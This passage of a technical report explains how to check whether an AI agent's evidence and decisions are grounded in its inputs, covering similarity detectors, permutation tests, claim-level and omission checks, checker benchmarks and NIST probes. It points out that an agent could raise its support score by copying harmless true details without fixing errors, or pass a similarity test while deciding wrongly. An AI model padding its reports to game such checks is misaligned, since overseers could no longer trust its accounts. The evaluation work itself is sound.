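Sinha also tested embedding similarity alone on HaluEval, with two models, and it again flagged 100% of faithful answers. The detector had worked perfectly on swapped answers because they had little to do with the document they were checked against, but HaluEval's false answers stayed on the subject. To catch 95% of them, the threshold had to drop to 0.06. Faithful answers averaged 0.30, well above that threshold, so they were flagged too.

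GPT-4o-mini, a small language model used as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers on HaluEval, but it caught only 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimated that the similarity-based detector would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers at that same detection rate, so the judge is better at telling faithful answers from false ones.

Marín, by contrast, reported an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity on HaluEval. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

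| | Sinha | Marín |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | Answer and source document | Question and answer |
| Part of HaluEval | Not specified; 629 false answers set the threshold | 10,000 question-answering items |
| Metric | Faithful answers flagged when 95% of errors are caught | AUROC over all thresholds |
| Result | 100% wrongly flagged | 0.941 |

The metrics account for some of the gap. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while Sinha's figure depends on the 5% of false answers that look most faithful. A detector can rank most pairs correctly and still do badly at that one demanding setting. But this can't be the whole explanation, at least for Sinha's combined detector. At a looser setting, it caught 80.6% of false answers and flagged 90.2% of faithful ones. Even if it did as well as possible everywhere else, its AUROC could be no higher than:

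0.902 × 0.806 + 0.098 × 1 = 0.825

The difference in text pairs matters more. Marín never compared the answer with the document for this score, so 0.941 measures how well an answer fits its question. The false answers were also easy to tell from the correct ones. With the MiniLM model, the average similarity between a correct HaluEval answer and its false counterpart was 0.11, as one might expect from two unrelated texts. For the non-expert's answers from memory, the average was 0.72. On those pairs, similarity picked out the correct answer 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval.

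Answer length may also have contributed. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers tend to be longer than correct ones, including on HaluEval, and that simple length statistics often detect errors as well as more sophisticated methods do. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) also found that false answers were longer in 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents, averaging 76.5 words compared with 35.0 for faithful ones. A short name and a full sentence get different vectors regardless of which is true. When answers are compared with a document, a long false answer that repeats much of the text could look more faithful than a correct two-word answer. When they are compared with a question, the same difference in form could help separate false answers from correct ones. Marín kept lengths within 20% of each other in the non-expert's set, but neither study did so on HaluEval,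 so the size of this effect is unknown.

Marín's other results also suggest that 0.941 reflects the benchmark more than an ability to detect falsehood. The AUROC was 0.365 on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions. This is worse than guessing because the misconceptions were closer to the questions than the true answers were.

RAGTruth is probably the most relevant of these tests for a team checking an agent, because its errors come from models doing ordinary tasks. HaluEval's false answers come from ChatGPT, which was asked to write them. The 88% is based on only 65 faithful answers, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is 77%.

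Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, built NameRank, a score for how widely language models recognize a person or a piece of software. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people and pieces of software and had another model check whether each answer contained a specific, true fact. They also measured each answer's embedding similarity to a reference description. Similarity averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not but still attempted an answer, many of them fabricated. With so many answers, the difference in averages is not due to chance, but the two groups overlap too heavily for any similarity threshold to sort individual answers. An invented biography of a computer scientist resembles the real one because both discuss computer science.

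### Similarity does not chain

Copa's policies had an average similarity of 0.64 to the dialogue state and 0.48 to the replies. With these averages, the replies could still have no similarity to the dialogue state.

Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality: the angle between the two outer texts can be as large as the sum of the angles along the way. Take a single case with these values. A cosine of 0.64 is an angle of about 50.2°, and a cosine of 0.48 is about 61.3°. Their sum is 111.5°, so the lowest possible cosine between the outer texts is:

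cos(111.5°) = 0.64 × 0.48 − √(1 − 0.64²) × √(1 − 0.48²) ≈ −0.37

If the angles open in the same direction instead, they differ by 11.1° and the cosine is 0.98. The two link scores are therefore consistent with any cosine from −0.37 to 0.98. Real sentences about the same conversation rarely have strongly negative cosines, but a value near zero is well within the range and would mean that the reply had little to do with the state that prompted it.

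Each link in a chain of texts needs a very high similarity score to guarantee much similarity between the first and last texts. With two equal links, each must score at least 0.91 to guarantee 0.64 between the first and last texts. Three links of 0.90 guarantee only 0.22. The chain from raw inputs to evidence, decision and message has three links, so a team that wants to know whether the message is still about the inputs should compare the message with the inputs directly.

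### Where the score is useful

Like keyword recall, embedding similarity is a good way to find outputs that are about the wrong thing, such as a message about a different order. The swapped answers in Sinha's test are this kind of error, and the detector found 96% of them with no false alarms.

Reviewers can also reasonably use the score to decide which cases to read first. In ten runs that Li and colleagues checked with a language model, the share of supported sentences correlated at 0.43 with the model's rating of how well the evidence supported the answer. Ten runs is a small sample, but a ranking only needs to put more of the problems near the top than a random order would. The ranking works best among cases of the same type and similar length, since otherwise short answers may rank higher or lower for reasons unrelated to their quality.

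A high score should not exempt a case from review. Sinha suggests using embeddings as a low-compute first filter and sending only flagged answers to a language model. On data like HaluEval, such a filter would either pass many false answers or send nearly every answer to the language model. A team that reviews low-scoring cases should therefore also review a random sample of high-scoring ones, where a wrong amount or a missing "not" is most likely to appear.

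The similarity score is unsuitable for approving a single refund, dose or payment, or for checking whether a message reverses a decision. A team also shouldn't report the share of sentences above a threshold as an accuracy rate, or compare two agents whose scores come from different embedding models. For amounts and dates, ordinary code that extracts and compares the values is more reliable and takes less compute.

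## How to run a permutation test and what its p-value shows

A permutation test compares the average score of the true pairs with the averages of many random re-pairings. It produces a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Copa's researchers reported p < 0.001 at all three links. Such a small p-value is good evidence that the pairs are not matched at random, but an agent can get one even if many of its decisions have nothing to do with its evidence.

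### The algorithm

Take n cases, each with one evidence text and one decision. The test has six steps:

1. Choose a score, such as cosine similarity, before looking at any results.
2. Score every evidence text against every decision, which gives an n by n table with the true pairs on the diagonal.
3. Average the diagonal. This is the observed score.
4. Shuffle the decisions so that each evidence text gets one at random, and average the scores of the new pairs. Repeat this m times.
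5. Count b, the number of re-pairings that score at least as high as the true pairs.
6. Report p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The embedding model encodes each text only once, so thousands of re-pairings take very little compute. On average, a random shuffle leaves one case with its own decision. Shuffles that leave any case with its own decision should be kept, because the test's guarantee depends on drawing from all possible orderings.

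*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the permutation test is valid for any score, as long as the analyst fixes the score in advance. A team that tries five embedding models and reports the one with the smallest p-value loses that guarantee.

Suppose the refund agent handled four cases, with these similarities:

| | Decision 1: refuse, too late | Decision 2: refuse, item worn | Decision 3: refund, item damaged | Decision 4: refund, parcel lost |
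|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Evidence 2 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Evidence 3 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Evidence 4 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The diagonal averages 0.64. Four decisions have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orderings, so we can score all of them instead of drawing some at random. Swapping decisions 3 and 4 gives 0.655, which is higher than the true pairing's score. The other 22 orderings score between 0.35 and 0.54. Two of the 24 orderings, counting the true one, therefore score at least 0.64, so p = 2/24, or 0.083. The full list already includes the true pairing, so we don't need to add it separately. If the true pairing had scored highest, p would have been 1/24, or 0.042, the smallest value possible with four decisions.

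SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, includes this test, but two of its default settings are wrong for this purpose. By default, it tests whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, so the user has to select "pairings" instead. The default p-value is also two-sided, which makes it twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. A team that wants to know whether true pairs score higher than random ones should select "greater".

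### Why p has a floor

The "+1" in the formula follows from the null hypothesis. If the pairs were matched at random, the true pairing would be one more random pairing, equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 pairings, so the chance that b or fewer re-pairings score at least as high as the true one would be (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Many analysts report b / m instead, which can equal zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout genetics research and worked out its effect. If an analyst rejects the null hypothesis whenever b / m is at most α, the actual rate of false alarms is:

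false alarm rate = (⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

The brackets mean rounding down. With 100 re-pairings and α = 0.001, the rate is 1/101, or about 0.0099, nearly ten times what the analyst intended.

| Re-pairings (m) | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 |

Cohn and colleagues used 100 re-pairings to test grounding in Copa, so the standard formula could not have given them p < 0.001. They must have used another estimator, which they don't name. It could have been b / m, which is zero if no re-pairing reaches the true score, or an estimator designed for this situation, such as the one described in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*. For the other two links they used 1,000 re-pairings, which makes the smallest possible p-value under the standard formula just under 0.001. The formula could therefore have given their reported values, but only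 if none of the 1,000 re-pairings reached the true score.

The grounding result would probably still hold under a proper calculation, since 0.43 is far above 0.21. Such errors matter more when a team runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

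The added one is justified because a p-value has to control false alarms when the null hypothesis is true, and in that case the true pairing comes from the same distribution as the shuffled ones. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes an objection by the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso that if the null hypothesis is false, the true pairing comes from a different distribution and should not be counted with the shuffled ones. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate a tail probability. The correction also has almost no downside here, since a team that wants a lower minimum p-value can run more re-pairings.

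More re-pairings don't help when there are too few cases. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) asked language models to rank the features of a data set by importance. For a data set about iris flowers, two models' rankings perfectly matched the ranking of features by how strongly they were associated with the species, and the reported p-value is 0.000. But the data set has only four features, which can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a permutation test would give a p-value of 0.042 (1/24), or 0.083 (2/24) if it also counted perfect disagreement as extreme.

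### Exchangeability and restricted shuffling

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Conversations usually violate this assumption. Copa's 238 turns, for example, came from far fewer student pairs, and turns by the same students on the same task have much in common.

As an extreme example, suppose each of the four refund cases came from a long conversation in which the agent restated the same evidence and decision 25 times. The table would have 100 rows. A test that shuffled all 100 freely would treat them as independent and return the lowest possible p-value, which is 0.0001 with 9,999 re-pairings. But the agent handled only four cases, so the correct p-value is still 0.083.

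Free shuffling also rewards texts for sharing a topic, so the true pairs can win simply because both texts are about drones.

The usual remedy is to restrict the shuffling. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, divide data into blocks and shuffle only where the null hypothesis permits it. They give the example of people measured several times in each of several sessions, where measurements may be exchangeable within a session but not across sessions. For an agent, the choice of block determines what the test can show:

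| Shuffle decisions | Question answered | What could still explain a small p |
|---|---|---|
| Across all cases | Do true pairs match better than random texts from the agent's whole workload? | Both texts concern the same task |
| Within a task | Do they match better than other pairs on the same task? | Both texts concern the same students or customer |
| Within a session | Does each decision fit its own turn better than other turns in the conversation? | Both texts come from the same stage of the conversation |
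| Within a decision type | Does each refusal fit its own case better than other refused cases? | Both texts repeat the same details |

In the refund example, shuffling within a decision type allows only four orderings, because the two refusals can swap and so can the two refunds. The averages are 0.64, 0.655, 0.51 and 0.52, so p rises from 0.083 to 2/4, or 0.5. Most of the apparent evidence came from the difference between refusals and refunds. But with only four orderings, the smallest possible p is 1/4, so these four cases could not have given a convincing result in either direction.

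Shuffling within a decision type also cannot show whether the agent chose the right type. If the agent refused every request it should have approved, each refusal could still mention the details of its own case and match that case well.

Restricting the shuffling reduces the number of possible re-pairings and often the test's power to detect a real link. The number of possible re-pairings is the product of the factorials of the block sizes. A block of seven turns has 5,040 orderings, so even a few such blocks provide more than enough re-pairings. A block with one turn doesn't increase the number. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if every block contains a single case, the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

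Teams can also define blocks by two factors. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) covers shuffling inside each cell of a grid, which for Copa would mean one pair of students on one task. The test stays valid however much the cells differ, but the turns inside a cell must be exchangeable. Turns in a conversation are only roughly exchangeable, because early ones may concern setting up variables and later ones testing the program. A team could limit swaps to nearby turns. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) gives a similar example from ecology, where permutations are restricted by location. Such schemes need more care, because an arbitrary set of allowed swaps does not automatically give a valid p-value.

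For most agents, shuffling within a task is a sensible main test. Free shuffling is still useful as an alarm for a broken pipeline.

### What a small p-value leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the pairs are not matched at random. This can happen when nearly all the pairs are good or when only a minority are.

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, describe a similar problem in brain research. Researchers tested whether a program could use brain scans to tell which task a person was doing more accurately than chance. True accuracy cannot be below chance, so if its average across people is at chance, nobody's scans carry the information. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average is at chance therefore shows only that some people's scans carry it. Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating the share of people who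 show the effect.

A similar estimate is possible for an agent. Copa's true pairs at the second link averaged 0.64 and its shuffled pairs 0.39. Suppose that good pairs average 0.70 and that bad pairs are no better than random ones. If q is the share of bad pairs, then:

0.70 × (1 − q) + 0.39 × q = 0.64

q = 0.06 / 0.31 ≈ 0.19

If good pairs average 0.70, about 19% of the pairs, or roughly 46 of 238 turns, could be no better than random. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed average. The share is 39% if good pairs average 0.80 and 4% if they average 0.65. Cohn and colleagues' scores are compatible with all three averages, and only a hand-checked sample could show what good pairs score.

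The p-value doesn't help to choose between them. If 80% of an agent's pairs were no better than random, its average would be about 0.45. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the 238 turns are independent, the shuffled averages would have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The observed average would be about six standard deviations above that mean, and p would be the smallest value the test can give.

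Reversing decisions has even less effect. Suppose someone swapped "refuse" and "approve" in every decision, and this made each decision slightly less similar to all the evidence texts, by the same amount for each text. Every ordering uses each decision exactly once, so the total score of every ordering would fall equally, and the count b and the p-value would stay the same. In practice the drop would vary a little between evidence texts, but embedding similarity responds so weakly to negation that the p-value would barely change, and an agent that made the wrong decision every time could pass the test.

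The p-value also depends on the number of cases. Here is the approximate one-sided p for a gap of 0.02 between true and shuffled pairs, again with a standard deviation of 0.15 and independent cases:

| Cases | Gap | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

The agent is no better in the last row than in the first. A company that logs thousands of cases a day will get a tiny p-value for almost any link, however weak, so it can't use the p-value to compare two agents with different amounts of traffic or to check whether one agent is improving.

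### Harder baselines

A random decision from another case is easy to beat, much like the swapped answers that Sinha's detector caught almost perfectly. A more demanding baseline uses alternatives that resemble the true pair. For the customer who asked for a refund after 34 days, a team could use these:

| Baseline | Example | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random decision | Replace a broken lamp | The score responds to the subject |
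| Near-miss decision | Refuse a return made after 41 days | The score responds to the details of the case |
| Minimally edited evidence | "24 days" instead of "34 days" | The score responds to the fact that determines the decision |
| Opposite action | Approve the refund | The score responds to the direction of the decision |

The team scores these alternatives without running the agent again. A script can make many of the edits, such as changing a number or replacing "refuse" with "approve". Someone should check a sample, because the opposite action is not always wrong. A tutor might reasonably respond to the same confused student with either a question or a hint.

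These baselines need a different permutation test because each case now has two scores, one for the true pair and one for the altered pair. If the measure can't distinguish the pairs, chance determines which score is higher. The test therefore swaps the two scores in randomly chosen cases and recalculates the average difference. SciPy's "samples" setting does this. With n cases there are 2ⁿ possible arrangements, so with ten cases the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

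Suppose the true decision scores higher than its opposite in 104 of 200 cases, or 52%. A simple count of wins gives a p-value of about 0.31. This result reflects a fault in the measure, whatever the quality of the agent's decisions. A team that sees such a result, which is likely with embedding similarity, should use a different score for that kind of error. The permutation test can stay the same, because it works with a rule-based check or a language model's rating as well as with cosine similarity.

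### What to report with the p-value

The most useful number is the effect size, the gap between true pairs and the baseline. For Copa's second link, it is 0.64 − 0.39 = 0.25. In a small sample, the baseline should include only mismatched pairs. In the four-case example, the average over all orderings is 0.47, but a quarter of the pairs in that average are true pairs. The 12 mismatched pairs average 0.415, so the gap is about 0.23 instead of 0.17.

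The confidence interval for the gap should allow for related cases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, calculates one by drawing whole clusters (sets of related cases, such as all the turns from one customer) at random, with replacement, and recomputing the result each time. Drawing single turns instead would make the interval too narrow, a problem that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) examined for language model benchmarks. With seven turns per cluster and a correlation of 0.3 between turns in the same cluster, the standard error is √(1 + 6 × 0.3), or about 1.7, times as large as for independent turns.

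For Copa, the clusters should be the pairs of students, since turns by the same students are related even when the task changes. Cohn and colleagues count 33 pairs in the first version of their paper and 11 in the revised one, and either number is small for a dependable interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas, including those that adjust for clusters, fail on small data sets. With so few pairs, it is better to publish each pair's average so that readers can see how much the averages differ.

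The report should show how scores are distributed over cases. A histogram with a second peak near the baseline suggests that some of the pairs are unrelated, which an average can't show. The report can also count how many evidence texts score highest with their own decision. In the four-case example, only those in cases 1 and 2 do, so a reviewer would start with cases 3 and 4, the two refunds.

For an invented evaluation of 400 refund decisions, the full result might read:

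> Mean similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for decisions of the same type from other cases. The gap was 0.12 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.16, resampling whole customers). The true decision scored above the median of the mismatched ones in 71% of cases and above the opposite action in 52%. A permutation test with 9,999 re-pairings within decision type gave p = 0.0001.

The 52% matters most to anyone who wants to use this score to catch wrongly refused refunds, because it shows that the score barely separates refusals from approvals.

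## Checking the extracted evidence against the raw inputs

To find an error such as "24 days" in place of "34 days", a checker has to split the evidence into separate statements and compare each one with the records. This claim-level check finds statements the agent should not have written. Finding facts that the agent wrongly left out requires a second check, which starts from the inputs.

### Splitting the evidence into claims

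The usual model for this is FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues for measuring how much of a long text is factually correct. It splits the text into short statements that each make one assertion, then checks them one at a time against a source. For an agent's evidence, the procedure has four steps:

1. Split the evidence into single claims that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with "the parcel".
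2. Find the passage in the raw inputs that bears on each claim.
3. Judge the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the same calculation as a formula. With C for the claims, R for the raw inputs and g for the rule that judges a claim:

support rate = (1/|C|) Σ 1[ g(c, R) = supported ]

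If the evidence contains no checkable claims, this formula divides zero by zero. A program that treats "no errors found" as a perfect score would then reward an agent for writing "I reviewed the order carefully". Under Khatchadourian's rule, the program instead reports that there was nothing to check. *VERDI* (2026), a method for LLM judges, likewise returns a "nothing to verify" verdict. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) assigns a neutral 0.5, but a separate label is safer because, once averaged, 0.5 can't be distinguished from the score of a half-supported text.

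Language models now split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense without their context. A similar review in *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 text segments. Leaving a compound claim whole is the more dangerous fault. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes verifiers that accepted such claims when the source supported only part of them. For example, a verifier could accept "The item was unused and the customer asked to return it on 12 April" because the date is right, even if the records don't describe the item's condition.

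### The refund case, claim by claim

Suppose the agent that miscounted the days had written fuller evidence: "The parcel arrived on 9 March and the customer asked to return it on 12 April. That is 24 days, within the 30-day limit."

| Claim | Relevant input | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrived on 9 March | Delivery 9 March | Supported |
| The customer asked to return it on 12 April | Return request 12 April | Supported |
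| 24 days passed between the two | The two dates, which are 34 days apart | Contradicted |
| The limit is 30 days | Limit 30 days | Supported |
| The request came within the limit | The two dates and the limit | Contradicted |

The support rate is 3/5, or 0.6. If the agent had written only "24 days", the rate would have been 0/1. If it had added the correct order number, item, price, color and payment method, the rate would have been 8/10. An agent can therefore raise its support rate by copying harmless details, without correcting the mistake. A team should count contradicted claims separately and flag any case with an error in a fact that the refund rule uses.

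Contradicted claims also have to stay in the denominator. Kamelhar's score sorts claims into grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), the last being valid additional findings that conflict with nothing else:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

Each letter stands for the total weight of the claims in that group. Claims read from a tool result get more weight than claims the model inferred. The penalty ρ lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights and ρ = 0, the refund evidence above would score a perfect 3/3 even though its number of days is wrong. On 1,000 items from a fact-checking benchmark, setting ρ to 0 raised Kamelhar's average score by 0.058.

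With any ρ below 1, though, a claim that the inputs contradict lowers the score less than one they don't address. The same evidence scores 3/4 with ρ = 0.5, but it would score 3/5 if the inputs merely failed to address the two wrong claims. For refunds, a contradiction should lower the score more.

### Finding what the evidence left out

Evidence can pass the claim-level check and still lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the shop allows 60 days for items that arrived damaged, and the customer's request mentions a crack. The evidence "34 days since delivery; the limit is 30 days" contains two supported claims but omits the crack, so the agent will wrongly refuse the refund. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify.

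The check for omissions therefore runs in the other direction. The team first uses the refund rule to list the facts the decision needs, then looks up each one in the raw inputs and checks whether the evidence gives the same value:

coverage = facts kept / (facts kept + facts missing or wrong)

| Fact the decision needs | Raw inputs | Evidence: "34 days; limit 30 days" | Evidence: "24 days; limit 30 days" |
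|---|---|---|---|
| Days since delivery | 34 | Kept | Wrong |
| Ordinary limit | 30 days | Kept | Kept |
| Damage on arrival | Crack reported | Missing | Missing |
| Limit for damaged items | 60 days | Missing | Missing |
| Coverage | | 2/4 | 1/4 |

The result depends on which facts are listed as needed. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio but takes the facts from the source texts, after filtering out irrelevant ones. A source fact counts as covered only if a statement in the output entails it. "34 days" entails neither 9 March nor 12 April, since many pairs of dates are 34 days apart. A strict check would therefore mark both dates as missing and penalize a correct calculation, much as keyword recall does. Listing "days since delivery" as the needed fact avoids this.

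Dejl and colleagues compared three automatic ways to find missing facts, and then read 50 outputs of each by hand:

| Method | How it works | Outputs with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Splits both texts into statements and tests which ones entail which | 48% |
| Questions and answers | Writes questions about the texts, answers them from each text and compares the answers | 66% |
| Direct | Gives a language model both texts and asks for the covered and missing facts | 88% |

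The entailment method judges statements without their context, and it needs many comparisons (11,900 for an output with 10 statements and a source with 100). The direct method is the simplest, but its results varied more with the choice of language model, and on longer texts it sometimes failed to match statements that had the same meaning but different wording. For the refund agent, the question method has the advantage of finding wrong values as well as missing ones. For example, the answer to "How many days passed between delivery and the request?" is 34 according to the records and 24 according to the faulty evidence.

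Many decisions have no written rule from which to derive the list. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widespread, so that it learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to keep. The model then flags important sentences missing from an AI-written summary. Across 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a full pipeline of language models. These counts do not show how many omissions both methods missed.

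The list is even harder to write when an agent condenses its notes partway through a task, before anyone knows which facts it will need. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can shrink to the same summary, after which the model cannot tell them apart. In an experiment from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model's store of 2,000 pharmacology facts was compressed to about a thirty-seventh of its length. Asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were gone. A claim-level check of such a summary could find nothing false even though most of the facts are missing. Agents that condense their notes should keep the originals where they can look them up.

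### Tools for judging a claim

| Tool | Works well for | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching and arithmetic | Dates, amounts and identifiers in known fields | Rejects rounded or calculated values in free text |
| Entailment model | Short claims with a short relevant passage | Misjudges claims that need wider context |
| Trained fact-checker | Large numbers of claims against documents | Weaker in fields it was not trained on |
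| LLM judge | Paraphrase, several passages, unusual cases | Strictness varies between models |

Exact matching is the best choice when the inputs have labeled fields. The shop's system stores the two dates as dates, so a few lines of code can subtract them and compare the result with the agent's number. Searching the records for "34" would fail because that number doesn't appear in them. Khatchadourian notes that matching numbers still don't show whether a value is above or below a limit.

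Free text is harder to check. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a checker with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule decided 136 claims and rejected 107 of them even though human annotators considered them supported. A language model can also be too literal. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3, acting as the judge, marked claims false because of rounding alone until the researchers changed its instructions. A team should therefore decide in advance how much rounding to allow.

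Loose matching can instead accept misquotations. VERDI accepts a quotation if at least 80% of its words match the source. A ten-word quotation with "24" in place of "34" would pass with a 90% match, so numbers inside quotations need a separate exact comparison.

Entailment models and trained fact-checkers take a document and a claim and return a verdict or a probability. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett published in 2024, showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at this task. Small models were attractive mainly because they cost less. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that running the LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Checking a response claim by claim with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it.

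Small checkers often need training for their field. *FISCAL* (2025) further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on financial claims. The model's F1, a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 60 to 71 on one outside financial test and from 53 to 61 on another.

LLM judges need no training, and a more expensive one is not necessarily better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and cited web pages. In one example, a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum, so the page was relevant but did not support the claim. On factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 at 0.75, while GPT-5-mini had 0.71 at roughly a twenty-third of the cost per decision. The confidence intervals of all eight judges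 overlapped. Judges with similar F1 scores still differed in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones, so a team has to know which of those errors it can tolerate.

### Standings on grounding benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact tests the checkers on 11 datasets in which people labeled whether a document supports each claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%.

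In mid-November 2026, the top published system was nimble-v4-max at 79.5%, followed by Clef (79.0%), Decider v1.2 and Jev 1.13.0 (both 78.7%) and d1-ultra (78.5%). All five are "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report 79.51% (95% interval 78.47% to 80.53%) for their system, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose language model. It is statistically tied with nimble-v4-max.

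The two underlying rates are more useful for choosing a checker than the ranking. Hobbs and Hinson measured them on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| First decision model alone | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Second decision model alone | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| General-purpose language model alone | 79.7% | 79.5% |

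Even the strictest checker here missed about a fifth of unsupported claims. Results also vary widely with the material. On the full test set, nimble-v4-max scored 90.5% on RAGTruth and 60.4% on a set of answers to experts' questions. A team can therefore correct for a checker's errors only after measuring its error rate on the team's own cases.

Other benchmarks test the models that write the text. Hobbs and Hinson cite the October 2026 edition of Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize documents. The latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%, so a newer model is not necessarily safer for extracting evidence. Vectara scores the summaries with a trained checker and counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination, so the checker's mistakes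 affect the ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages a grounding test with three tests of other skills, so its headline number reflects more than grounding.

### Three questions about a citation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, asks three questions about a source, only one of which is about support. In March 2026 it released the *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes*, a program that writes a research report from a set of documents, then uses an LLM judge to score every citation. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* calls each of these automatic checks a probe.

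| Probe | Question | How the refund agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the source support the claim? | It writes "24 days" and cites dates that are 34 days apart |
| Completeness | Does the text capture the source's full message? | It cites the policy for the 30-day limit and leaves out the 60 days for damaged items |
| Sufficiency | Is the source strong enough for the claim? | It cites one late return as proof that the customer always returns things late |

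The completeness probe also checks whether the report preserves the source's level of certainty. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example that "suggests" in a source must not become "proves" in the report. The sufficiency probe checks for broad claims based only on local findings. An ordinary claim-level check might catch either fault, but a judge that gives one overall verdict can easily pass a claim because the source is on the right subject and mostly supports it. Separate verdicts also show what to fix. The agent can restore a missing condition from the same source, but a claim that is too broad needs a better source or weaker wording.

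The completeness probe cannot replace the omission check. It starts from a citation, so it cannot examine the customer's message about the crack if the agent never cites it. NIST lists probes for whole sections, including their coverage, as future work.

### EVIDENT: successful answers without evidence

The checks so far assume that the agent read the necessary inputs. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) tests this assumption on agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Its benchmark has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Some require matching everyday words to a site's own labels or inferring unstated needs, and others depend on visual details such as a badge or a photo.

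Each task comes with a checklist of facts the agent must see before it can justify an answer. For a request to find furniture for occasional guests in a tiny apartment, the checklist includes confirmation on the product page that people can sleep on the furniture. The checklist doesn't specify which product to choose or how to navigate the site. When two annotators independently wrote checklists for 50 tasks, they required equivalent evidence in 48.

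For each task t, s is 1 if the answer appears to complete the task, e is 1 if the agent saw all the required evidence, and g is 1 if that evidence supports the answer's main claims. Over the set of tasks T, this gives three nested rates:

task success rate (TSR) = (1/|T|) Σ s(t)

evidence success rate (ESR) = (1/|T|) Σ s(t) × e(t)

grounded success rate (GSR) = (1/|T|) Σ s(t) × e(t) × g(t)

| Rate | Gemini | Claude | GPT | MolmoWeb-8B | Fara-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
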